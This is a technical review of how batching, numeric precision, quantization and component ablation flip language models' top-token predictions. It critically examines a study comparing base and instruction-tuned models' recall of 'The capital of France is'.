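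The formula does not include the average margin, so a model with a higher average can still have more answers flip. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and a perturbation moves every margin by 0.1 in a random direction. Model A has an average margin of 5, but 20 of its answers have a margin below 0.1. Model B has an average margin of 3, but only 2 such answers. About 10 of A's answers flip, compared with about 1 of B's.

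Doubling the size of the disturbance should double the flips, just as doubling the density of near-ties would. Near-ties matter more in practice because the disturbance from a given source is often about the same size everywhere. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* measured the rounding differences caused by batching and found that their typical size changed by only 3% as the batch grew from 2 prompts to 64, and by about 5% with position in the text. They were slightly smaller where the model was uncertain. Margins, by contrast, range from zero to more than 10, so they largely determine which positions flip.

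### Flips caused by batching

Batching affects rounding because a server that processes several prompts together adds the same numbers in a different order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* counted the resulting flips by running Qwen2.5-0.5B in float16, a 16-bit number format, on each text alone and then in a batch of 32. Running each text alone a second time produced no flips, so the differences came from batching.

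| Margin when run alone | Positions | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 7,821 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 14,090 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 8,166 | 0 |

The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all in the lowest band. More than 95% of the positions in that band kept their top token. About half of the disturbances in 16-bit formats are exactly zero because the underlying error is smaller than the smallest step the format can represent.

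A separate run compared three number formats on the same model. They differ in how many binary digits they keep after the leading one.

| Format | Digits kept | Typical change in margin | Flips in 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0837 | 320 |

The float16 count is lower than in the first run, probably because the two runs used different graphics cards. Switching from float16 to bfloat16 made the disturbance about 8 times as large and produced about 7 times as many flips, close to the proportional increase the formula predicts. By the same proportion, float32 should produce about 0.05 flips in a test of this length, so a count of zero is expected. A much longer test might produce a few.

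These rates may not hold in other setups. In one test in bfloat16 with texts of 384 tokens, batching changed about 54% of the margins when the batch held 8 or 16 prompts, but none when it held 32. With texts of 512 tokens, it changed none at any batch size, so a test using only texts of that length would have missed the effect. The software evidently adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the input.

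### Flips caused by the number format

Running a model in two number formats is a harsher test than batching. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compared bfloat16 with float16 on 100 math problems, using the chat version of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The outputs differed on 59 problems. For each of these, the researchers examined the first position where the outputs differed, and for the other 41 they examined a matched position.

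| Average at the position examined | Outputs diverged | Outputs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the residual stream (layer 21) | 1.022 | 1.135 |
| Difference in the logits | 4.928 | 5.559 |
| Margin | 0.039 | 5.733 |

The disturbance was, if anything, slightly larger where the outputs agreed than where they diverged, while the margin was about 150 times as large. Part of the difference in margin is expected, because the researchers chose the diverging positions because their outputs had flipped, and small disturbances can flip only small margins. The more informative result is that the size of the disturbance did not distinguish the two groups.

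In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied. Some of these ties occur because bfloat16 represents logits only in coarse steps (0.0625 to 0.25, according to Felicio), so two slightly different scores can round to the same value. Across the models in that study, exact ties typically occurred at about 1.2% of positions in bfloat16.

Recomputing only the final matrix multiplication in float32, and only where the margin was below 0.001, raised the number of identical outputs from 41 to 63. Since this changed the computation at only about 1% of positions, it is good evidence that near-ties caused many of the divergences. It could not help with 29 of the diverging problems, where the margin was small but above the threshold. Using float32 for more of the network lowered agreement to 44%, because the extra precision changed some positions that had agreed before, and the text diverged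 from there.

One flipped token can change everything after it. In 24 of the 59 diverging problems, the two outputs had different lengths. The final answer often stays the same, though how often depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 19 of 100 math problems were correct in one format and wrong in the other, compared with 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in its own chat template. Qwen, the less stable of the two, was also less accurate, solving about 27% of the problems in that test compared with Llama's 66%.

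### Flips caused by compression

The same condition applies to compression, which usually means storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization) or setting some of them to zero (pruning).

Felicio made or collected 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on identical text and counted how often their top tokens differed. Using identical text kept an early difference from affecting later positions.

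The flip rate was almost equal to the average total variation across positions, where total variation is the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average total variation of 0.02 should therefore change the top token at about 2% of positions.

A simplified case explains why the ratio is close to 1. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, with a margin of $g$. The leader's probability is $\sigma(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, and a small shift $d$ in the margin moves about $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,|d|$ of probability from one token to the other. Averaged over positions whose margins are spread evenly with density $\rho$, the total variation is

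$$\text{TV} \approx \rho \, \overline{|d|} \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\, dg = \frac{\rho \, \overline{|d|}}{2}$$

because the integral is exactly one half. This is the same expression as the flip rate. Real text departs from the simplified case in two ways. Large margins are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. The two effects largely cancel.

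The match is only an empirical regularity. Felicio also proved an upper limit on the flip rate for a given total variation, and the compressed models typically reached only 16% of that limit, so a differently shaped perturbation could cause far more flips. In a later test on three new models, the ratio fell to 0.91 for one of them on computer code. Felicio did not test fine-tuning as a perturbation and warns that the ratio may not hold for it.

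Most flips were swaps between the top two tokens. In the typical copy, these swaps made up 92% of flips for small changes, and 87% when Felicio included somewhat larger changes. In the other flips, a token ranked third or lower took the lead, as "a" does in the example with "Paris" and "Lyon".

### Why KL divergence needs a square root

Reports on compressed models usually give the KL divergence, another measure of how far the probabilities have moved. For small perturbations, it grows with the square of the perturbation's size, whereas the number of flips grows in direct proportion. If two tokens have a margin of 0.4, lowering the leader's logit by 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.024 and a KL divergence of 0.0012. Lowering it by 0.2 instead about doubles the total variation, to 0.049, and quadruples the KL divergence, to 0.0049.

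The general reason is that KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. It is therefore at the bottom of a curve, where the slope is zero and the first term that matters is the squared one:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2} \text{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

Here $\text{Var}_p(\Delta)$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. Doubling every change multiplies the variance by four, so one has to take the square root to get a quantity proportional to flips.

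For a given model and text, all nine types of alteration that Felicio studied fell within 5.5% of a single curve, on average. The relation begins to bend when the KL divergence exceeds about 0.25, and it no longer holds when weights are stored with only 2 bits, where 94% to 100% of top tokens change.

The conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts, mostly because of averaging. Reports give the average KL divergence over all positions, and the square root of that average generally differs from the average of the square roots. Suppose one text has a KL divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 positions, while another has 0.25 at 4 positions and zero at the other 96. Both average 0.01, which has a square root of 0.1, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 for the first text and only 0.02 for the second, so one would expect about a fifth as many flips in the second. Math solutions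 resemble the second text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the change.

KL divergence can mislead anyone choosing between two compressed models. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the figures came from different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more flips in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

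### Changed answers behind steady accuracy

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in an accuracy score. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much two models with the same score can differ. If a model and its compressed copy both score 60%, the questions they both get right could make up anywhere from 20% to 60% of the test.

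In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that such cancellation happens in practice. They defined a flip as a change from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, so a change of top token from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. Storing the chat version of Llama-2-70B in a 4-bit format lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.78 points. Yet 5.65% of its answers flipped, so about 3.2% went from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right.

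The near balance is surprising because there are several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin, which they measured as the difference in probability between the two best options. The margin averaged 0.758 when this model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. The 4-bit format changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. A model's right answers are therefore less likely than average to change, which is encouraging for factual recall, though 5% is still considerable.

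Compression can also make a model more sensitive to other disturbances. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared two ways of serving a prompt, one that reuses stored results from earlier processing and one that recomputes them. Each method gave the same output every time, but once the model was quantized, the two often disagreed. These differences rarely affected the final answer. In 1,300 comparisons on problems with numerical answers, there were 20 in which only one method was right, reuse in 13 and recomputing in 7. Counting badly formatted answers as wrong had inflated the number of such cases about fourfold.

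### Comparing base and tuned models

The 19 models in Felicio's study include the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 at 1 and 7 billion weights. The study does not report separate margins or flip rates for the two versions, so it does not show whether tuning made these models more or less stable. Its design would allow a fair comparison because one of its texts uses the same Wikipedia passages for every model, though Wikipedia prose would be a weak test of factual recall.

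Dutta and colleagues do provide figures for Llama-2. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions and the closest of their tests to factual recall, the results for the 70-billion-weight model were:

| Version | Accuracy before compression | Flips at 8 bits | Flips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 82.2% | 2.07% | 4.27% |
| Chat | 75.4% | 2.10% | 4.74% |

The versions are nearly identical at 8 bits, but the chat version has slightly more flips at 4 bits. Its lower starting score could account for the difference, since wrong answers flip more easily.

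The MMLU figures cover three sizes of Llama-2 but are harder to interpret. With the same 4-bit method, the percentages of changed answers were:

| Size | Base | Chat, right/wrong changes only | Chat, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14.3 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| 13 billion | 11.7 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| 70 billion | 7.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

The last column also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. It is unclear whether the base figures do, so we can't tell from this comparison whether tuning made the models more or less stable. Dutta and colleagues label the base figures as flips, which they define to exclude such changes. If the base figures do exclude them, tuning made the models more stable at every size. But in one passage they use the same word for the wider count. If the base figures include these changes, the chat models were slightly less stable at every size.

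In the batching study *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, base models predicting ordinary prose had a margin below 4 at about 79% to 88% of positions, compared with 41% for an instruction-tuned model solving math problems. This gap can't be attributed to tuning, because prose has many acceptable next words and a worked calculation has few. The study also found that ordinary fine-tuning on text similar to the test text cut flips by 22%, but that result doesn't show the effect of instruction tuning in general.

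### Factual answers under quantization

The studies of batching, number formats and total variation count every token equally, so a flip from "the" to "a" has the same weight as one from "Paris" to "Lyon". There is one hint that some answers are more likely to flip than ordinary text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* found that digits were eight times as common among flipped tokens as among all tokens, but it tested only math and code, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

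*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B on their recall of 9,696 facts, before and after quantization. The bitsandbytes library's 8-bit format lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in all three models. Its 4-bit format lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 2.8 in Qwen2.5-14B and 5.4 in Llama-3-8B.

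The losses varied widely between kinds of fact. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, with two 4-bit methods:

| Kind of fact | Uncompressed | bitsandbytes | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest city of a country | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evolution of a Pokémon | 100 | 89 | 91 |
| Chief executive of a company | 49 | 39 | 45 |
| Father of a person | 45 | 39 | 40 |
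| Mother of a person | 39 | 32 | 34 |
| All facts | 63.3 | 60.7 | 60.1 |

Accuracy tended to fall more on the kinds of facts that the model already often got wrong. Small margins would explain this, since many of the model's correct answers on such facts probably have only a narrow lead. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure margins, and the Pokémon facts show that a perfect score does not guarantee stability. They also report accuracy rather than changes to individual answers, so more answers may have changed than the totals suggest.

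They also estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, quantization reduced these contributions most in the last two layers. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced them in the middle and later layers but increased them in the final ones. Quantization therefore doesn't damage recall in the same layers in every model.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that quantized models scored lower than their 16-bit versions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models could have lost facts or become more likely to repeat popular errors.

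Capitals were among the facts that held up best in Wang and colleagues' tests. The overall accuracy of one 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 73% to 25%, but it still got 79% of capitals right. A study that uses only the prompt "The capital of France is" therefore tests a kind of fact that models usually retain well. A change in the top answer to that prompt may have more to do with its wording, which allows continuations such as "a", than with weak recall of Paris.

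## The perturbation test on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models

The most direct evidence on whether instruction tuning makes recall fragile comes from Jeong, who perturbed the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Jeong concludes that tuning made recall of one fact more fragile in Gemma, less fragile in Llama and no different in Qwen. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Whether base or tuned, the models that gave "Paris" a higher probability lost that answer less often.

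Jeong, who trained as a physician and an engineer, proposes examining language models much as doctors examine patients. The software for this is called Neural MRI, and the paper presents its experiments as four clinical cases. Case 3 perturbs base Gemma, and Case 4 compares all three pairs. On the project's website, Jeong calls the work a position paper and credits the case experiments to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

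### Components, perturbations and prompt

Each run used the prompt "The capital of France is". The software zeroed the output of one attention or MLP block, doubled it, or replaced it with its mean. A run counted as a failure if the model's top token changed. Case 3 covered two blocks in each of five layers of base Gemma, for a total of 10 components and 30 perturbations. Case 4 covered 8 components and 24 perturbations per model.

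The tested components are a small sample of each network. Each layer has two components, so Gemma has 52 (26 layers), Llama has 56 (28 layers) and Qwen has 72 (36 layers). The paper's statement that base Gemma has no single point of failure is based on tests of 10 of its 52 components, and Case 4 tested only 8 of Qwen's 72.

The tuned models probably received the bare sentence, without a chat template. Jeong describes the sentence as the standard prompt for all experiments and mentions no template. *Neural MRI Scanner*, the software's own page, describes entering a model and a prompt and doesn't mention a template either. If no template was used, both versions of each model processed the same words, in a format less familiar to the tuned version.

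### Three patterns and one explanation

| Model | Top token | Probability | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base | "a" | 20.7% | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, tuned | "Paris" | 20.2% | 8 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | "Paris" | 24.4% | 4 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | "Paris" | 69.8% | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | "Paris" | 45.1% | 3 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | "Paris" | 51.1% | 3 of 24 |

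Jeong calls the three patterns degradation, improvement and immutability, and explains them by what each base model could already do:

- Base Gemma lacked a circuit for recalling the fact, so tuning had to build one. The new circuit was concentrated in layer 22, and even slight disturbances could tip it over. Tuning also taught the model to format chat responses, and this habit competed with the fact. When tuned Gemma failed, its top token became a colon or a pair of asterisks.
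- Base Llama had a weak circuit, which tuning strengthened. Two of its failures disappeared, one from the attention block in layer 5 and one from the MLP block in layer 24.
- Base Qwen already had a strong circuit, and tuning could not change it much.

If this explanation is right, researchers could scan a base model to predict whether tuning will make it more or less robust. But each pattern has only one example, and the explanation came from the same three pairs it explains. To test it properly, researchers would need to predict the result for a fourth pair before anyone perturbed its tuned version.

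The causal traces do little to support the explanation in Llama. Restoring the MLP blocks in layers 0 and 2 recovered the most in both versions, with nearly identical scores. Jeong takes this as a sign that tuning reinforced an existing pathway. But a recovery score is a fraction of the model's own clean result, so it can stay the same whether or not the pathway has become stronger. Restoring a block as early as layer 0 may also do little more than put back the information about which country the prompt named.

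### Base Gemma held on to "a"

In Gemma, the perturbations tested whether the base version would still rank "a" first and whether the tuned version would still rank "Paris" first. Since base Gemma did not rank "Paris" first even before the perturbations, its 30 unchanged predictions don't show how firmly it holds the fact. A sound test would use only facts that both versions recall before any perturbation, which would exclude this prompt for Gemma.

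The two versions did not go through the same set of perturbations either. According to the paper, all six models went through the 24 perturbations of Case 4, but the result it reports for base Gemma comes from the 30 perturbations of Case 3.

Elsewhere in the paper, Jeong questions whether those 30 unchanged predictions show robustness. A model that keeps its answer after receiving new information is rigid, and the paper proposes measuring rigidity and robustness separately. This is a fair point about changes to a prompt, but zeroing a block gives the model no new information about France. The main problem is therefore still that the stable answer was "a".

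### Information about France in the base model

The explanation for Gemma also requires that the base model had no circuit for the fact, and Case 3 contains evidence against this. Jeong ran a causal trace in which the corrupted prompt named Poland instead of France. Restoring MLP blocks from the clean run gave recovery scores of 0.698 in layer 18, 0.488 in layer 19 and 0.767 in layer 22, where 1 is full recovery. Jeong concludes that these layers contain country-specific knowledge. In a second trace, which replaced the meaningful words with noise, layers 0 to 5 mattered most.

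The three scores add up to 1.95, so they can't be separate shares of a single total. Probably the layers' contributions overlap, or the later layers pass on what the earlier ones supplied.

Layer 22 is also where the paper places the circuit that tuning supposedly created, as Jeong notes. It seems more likely that the base model already distinguished France from Poland there and that tuning gave this information more influence over the next word. The strength of this objection depends on which token the recovery scores tracked. If it was "Paris", base Gemma already contained much of the pathway. If it was "a", the trace shows only that the country's name affected the probability of "a" as the next word, which is a weaker result.

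Other work suggests that tuning does not usually build such circuits from scratch. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studied prompts that contradict what a model has stored and found that tuning mostly changed how much weight the same late attention heads received.

Base models can also store facts that they don't produce on a given prompt. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in which a language model had to list every correct answer for a subject and a relation. A base model that completed text scored 0.6836, while its tuned version scored 0.5681 through its chat interface. Khalil and Mourad attribute the gap to the weights, but the interface differed too. Their final system also gave the base model worked examples, sampled 64 to 256 outputs and kept only the answers that recurred. The scores are therefore weak evidence about tuning,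 but they show how much a base model can recall with a suitable prompt.

### Probability predicts the failures

The paper reports only the probability of the top token, not the margin on which a flip depends. But a probability $p$ above one half guarantees a margin of at least

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For tuned Llama this is ln(0.698/0.302), or 0.84. Below one half there is no such guarantee. These are the five models that ranked "Paris" first, in order of probability:

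| Model | Probability of "Paris" | Smallest possible margin | Failures out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tuned | 20.2% | 0 | 8 |
| Llama, base | 24.4% | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen, base | 45.1% | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen, tuned | 51.1% | 0.04 | 3 |
| Llama, tuned | 69.8% | 0.84 | 2 |

Models that gave "Paris" a higher probability failed less often, with one tie. Randomly shuffling the five failure counts among the models would produce this order once in 60 times. The pattern deserves some suspicion because there are only five models, four of them come in pairs, and the pattern was noticed after the fact. Still, it fits all five models without taking into account whether they were tuned.

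Base Gemma seems to break the rule, since it had no failures with a probability of only 20.7%. But its top token was "a" rather than "Paris", and its margin may have been much larger. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the runner-up had 5% in base Gemma and a colon had 18% in tuned Gemma. The margin would be 1.42 for "a" in the base model and only 0.12 for "Paris" in the tuned one. A perturbation that let the runner-up gain 0.5 would then change the tuned model's top token but not the base model's. Knowing the actual runner-up probabilities would settle much of the question.

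The margin and circuit explanations can both be true, because a poorly built circuit could cause a small margin. Measuring how far each perturbation moves the lead of "Paris" over the same rival in both versions would help tell them apart. If the lead moves about equally far in both, tuning has changed only the size of the lead before perturbation. If it moves further in the tuned version, support for the fact depends more on the perturbed components than it does in the base version.

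### Differences that chance could produce

Llama improved from four failures to two. If both versions had the same underlying failure rate, a difference at least this large would occur with probability about 0.67, by Fisher's exact test. The test treats the two sets of runs as independent, although both versions presumably received the same 24 perturbations. Comparing only the runs whose outcome changed also gives little evidence of a real improvement. If two failures disappeared and no new ones appeared, both changes went in the same direction, which would happen by chance half the time.

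In Gemma, the difference between 0 of 30 and 8 of 24 is harder to dismiss. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0007, assuming the perturbations are independent. They may not be, because the 24 perturbations are three treatments of each of 8 components, and a component that causes a flip when zeroed may well do so when averaged. The eight failures could come from as few as three components, and comparing 3 of 8 components with 0 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.07.

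All of these figures describe a single prompt, so they leave open whether tuned Gemma is more fragile on facts in general.

### What the reported logit change measures

Jeong reports the size of each effect as a logit change, $\Delta L$, but doesn't define it. *Neural MRI Scanner* lists a "logit shift" among its outputs, also without defining it. The reported values rule out some possible definitions of $\Delta L$.

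The number can't be the change in the leader's margin, because "Paris" lost first place in tuned Gemma in a run with a value of +0.042. Reversing the sign would remove this contradiction, but then damaging Llama or Qwen by ablating one block in layer 0, which gave values between −17 and −19, would have increased the leader's margin by more than 17.

If $\Delta L$ is the change in the raw logit of the token that originally ranked first, all the values are possible, including the drop of 0.91 in base Gemma, where the token's probability rose. On this reading, the logit of "Paris" rose in the flip at +0.042, but the logit of a formatting token rose more, so the flip is not evidence that the perturbation damaged the recall of Paris.

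### Asterisks before the answer

The failures in tuned Gemma may not be factual errors. Two asterisks open bold text in Markdown, a formatting language that chat models often use, so the model may have been about to write "Paris" in bold. A colon could also come just before the name. The test recorded only the next token, so all 8 failures could have been followed by the correct answer.

The paper interprets the formatting tokens as a sign that chat habits interfere with recall, and there is some independent evidence that tuned models depend heavily on such habits. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) blocked certain tokens from the output of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. The tuned versions lost 17.4% to 48.1% on its measure of response quality, while the base versions ranged from a 7.1% gain to an 11.2% loss. Its explanation is that tuning teaches a narrow set of response templates, and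 that a model has few alternatives when it can't use them. This experiment restricted the output and did not perturb the activations. It makes it plausible that tuned Gemma strongly favors formatting tokens, but it does not show that this preference weakens recall of the fact.

### The failures in layer 0

Jeong considers the failures in layer 0 the most significant finding of Case 4:

| Ablated block | Logit change, base | Logit change, tuned |
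|---|---|---|
| Llama, MLP block in layer 0 | −17.6 | −17.4 |
| Qwen, attention block in layer 0 | −18.3 | −18.1 |

No other component had an effect nearly as large. If all the other logits had stayed the same, a fall of 17.6 in the logit for "Paris" would have cut its odds by a factor of about 44 million. Tuning made almost no difference, and the paper describes these weaknesses as built into the architecture and impossible to fix with any training. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which covers only one tuned version of each model.

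These failures probably have little to do with factual recall. Removing a large part of what layer 0 normally adds to the residual stream badly distorts the input to every later block. According to the paper, Llama can't produce coherent text when the layer 0 block is ablated, so it would presumably also fail on control prompts that require no stored fact.

The layer 0 failures also affect the comparison between versions. The MLP block in layer 0 failed in both versions of Llama, so it accounts for at least one of the two failures that remained after tuning, and perhaps both. In Qwen, the three treatments of the first attention block would be enough to produce all 3 failures in each version. If they did, the unchanged count would show only that both versions depend on that block, not how robustly either recalls the fact.

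According to Jeong, scans of the base models had predicted these failures. In Case 2, the layer 0 MLP block had an importance of 0.997 in Llama, and the layer 0 attention block had an importance of 1.000 in Qwen. Gemma relied on both kinds of block about equally and had no catastrophic failure. But the scan measures importance by corrupting activations and recording how much the output changes, so finding a large change when the same block is ablated is closer to repeating the measurement than to confirming a prediction. The contrast between the families is more interesting and fits the finding by Choe and colleagues that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen models than in most others.

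### Unequal doses

The same ablation can also be a stronger disturbance in one model than in another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put a number on this for tasks in which a model judges whether a statement is true. They pair each statement with one that differs only in the fact it asserts, and record how active a given neuron is on both. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the second minus the first, then setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

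$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. At 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. In this invented example, a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement:

| Activation on the false statement | Dose from zeroing | Dose from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
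| 2 | −5 | 7 |

Zeroing the neuron removes its signal exactly in the first row, but in the third row it pushes the neuron far past the value for the opposite statement. Tuning could shift a neuron's activations from the values in the first row to those in the third, and the tuned model would then fail more often under zeroing without being more fragile. The formula applies to single neurons and similar directions, not to the whole blocks in Neural MRI, but whole blocks have the same problem.

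Ahmad and colleagues also come closest to an independent test of the paper's contrast between families. They studied tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and measured the margin between true and false answers over many pairs of statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict:

| Model | Neurons | Share of the effect |
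|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 56.6% |

By this measure, Gemma depends on a few neurons about as much as the other models do. Most of the later directions that responded to these neurons pushed against the correct verdict in the undisturbed model. They pushed less as the main signal weakened, so the later layers made up for part of the loss. Ahmad and colleagues found the same response in the base versions, so it does not come from instruction tuning.

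This is not a replication, because judging a statement is a different task from supplying a missing name, the models are larger, and the shares measure how concentrated the support for an answer is rather than how often the answer flips.

### Stated limits and the missing replication

Jeong acknowledges that Neural MRI can't diagnose a model, because it doesn't cover how the model behaves in use or what instructions it runs under. Jeong also points out that the scans are snapshots. Case 4 compares only the start and the end of tuning, so nobody observed a circuit being built in Gemma. Scans of versions saved during tuning could show whether "Paris" gained support from new components or from ones that were already active.

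The test appears to have no published replication. The follow-up paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), collects 20 case reports on the behavior of AI models and grades the evidence for each on a four-level scale. Most are at the two lowest levels, and none has reached the highest, which requires independent replication. The one case at the third level is a controlled experiment on how a model's instructions can override its usual tendency to cooperate, so it does not bear on factual recall.

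A larger comparison of base and tuned models ranked the families differently, but it used another kind of disturbance. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) banned the tokens a model was most likely to produce and counted how many of its previously correct answers stayed correct. On trivia questions, the gap between base and tuned versions was small in every family. The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, kept 53% and 45% of their correct answers under the mildest ban. On math problems, tuning raised the share from 25% to 90% in Gemma-3-12B and made almost no difference in Llama. Gemma, the family that tuning made more fragile in Case 4, gained the most here. Banning tokens tests whether a model can find another way to express or work out an answer, so this result does not contradict the one for Gemma-2-2B. However, it gives no reason to expect that the three patterns are properties of the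 families rather than effects of one prompt.

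## Whether instruction tuning moves or rewrites stored facts

Instruction tuning seems to leave most stored facts where they were and mainly change how a model turns them into an answer. The broadest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two tuned versions of each, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one fully tuned. Their tests show where in a network a fact matters, but a fact's margin can shrink or grow without its location changing.

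### Maps of where a fact matters

Du and colleagues used a variant of causal tracing in which the model judges a statement. Each prompt gave four labeled examples, two true and two false, and ended with a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France. This statement is:". The matching true statement had Paris in place of Seattle. They ran the false statement many times, each time copying in one activation from the run on the true statement, and scored the result as

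$$M_i^l = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

for layer $l$ and position $i$. This log ratio equals the logit of "TRUE" minus the logit of "FALSE". Averaging over all pairs in a dataset gave a map with one value for each layer and position.

The activations that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token. The correlations between the base and tuned maps were:

| Dataset | Pairs (Llama / Mistral) | Llama, fully tuned | Llama, supervised only | Mistral, fully tuned | Mistral, supervised only |
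|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 238 / 229 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| The same, negated | 215 / 218 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.968 |
| "Larger than" | 406 / 389 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| "Smaller than" | 487 / 249 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Spanish words | 25 / 11 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| The same, negated | 33 / 15 | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.986 | −0.078 |
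| Facts from the tuning data | 55 / 37 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The one failure occurred because the supervised Mistral model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on negated Spanish statements even when they were false, so almost any patch appeared to work.

The last dataset tests whether tuning moves only the facts it trains on. GPT-4o extracted its statements from the supervised fine-tuning data, and their maps matched as closely as those for the other datasets. However, the statements varied in length, so Du and colleagues merged all positions into three groups, which leaves fewer places where two maps could differ.

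### What the maps leave out

Some of the agreement follows from the design and would appear even between two unrelated models. The two statements in a pair are identical up to the subject, so copying an activation from before the subject changes nothing. In the top layer, copying the activation at the last position always reproduces the verdict on the true statement, and copying the activation at any other position has no effect. Correlating the maps of Llama and Mistral would show how much of the 0.98 comes from the design.

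The maps also discard the margin. Du and colleagues divided each model's range of scores into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to zero and numbered the upper ten from 0.1 to 1. This invented example has four patched activations:

| Activation | Log ratio, base | Log ratio, tuned | Value in both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| C | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| D | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

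The two maps correlate perfectly. But with activation D in place, "TRUE" leads by 4.0 in the base model and by only 1.0 in the tuned one, so a perturbation that cuts the lead by 1.5 would change only the tuned model's answer. The difference at B, in the lower half of the range, also disappears.

Tuning can change the scale of such scores considerably. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their tuned versions whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Among texts of the same kind, the log-odds of the two answers had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the tuned ones. This shows that two models could have identical maps but quite different margins, although a wider spread doesn't make every margin larger.

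Even after binning, the maps differed in places. The largest difference between base and fully tuned Llama ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, and a gap of 0.5 represents at least a fifth of the original range. Averaging over pairs could hide further differences between individual facts.

The task also differs from completing "The capital of France is", since the statement already contains the country. The two number datasets, which are the largest for Llama, contain statements like "Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three", which hardly test stored facts. Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects do not predict where an edit will work, so even identical tracing maps would not prove that the facts are stored in the same weights.

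### Exchanging activations between base and tuned models

In a more demanding test, Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model's run on a true statement into the tuned model's run on a false one, then did the same from the tuned model to the base model. Activations from the base model almost always restored the preference for "TRUE" in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed to do so in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones.

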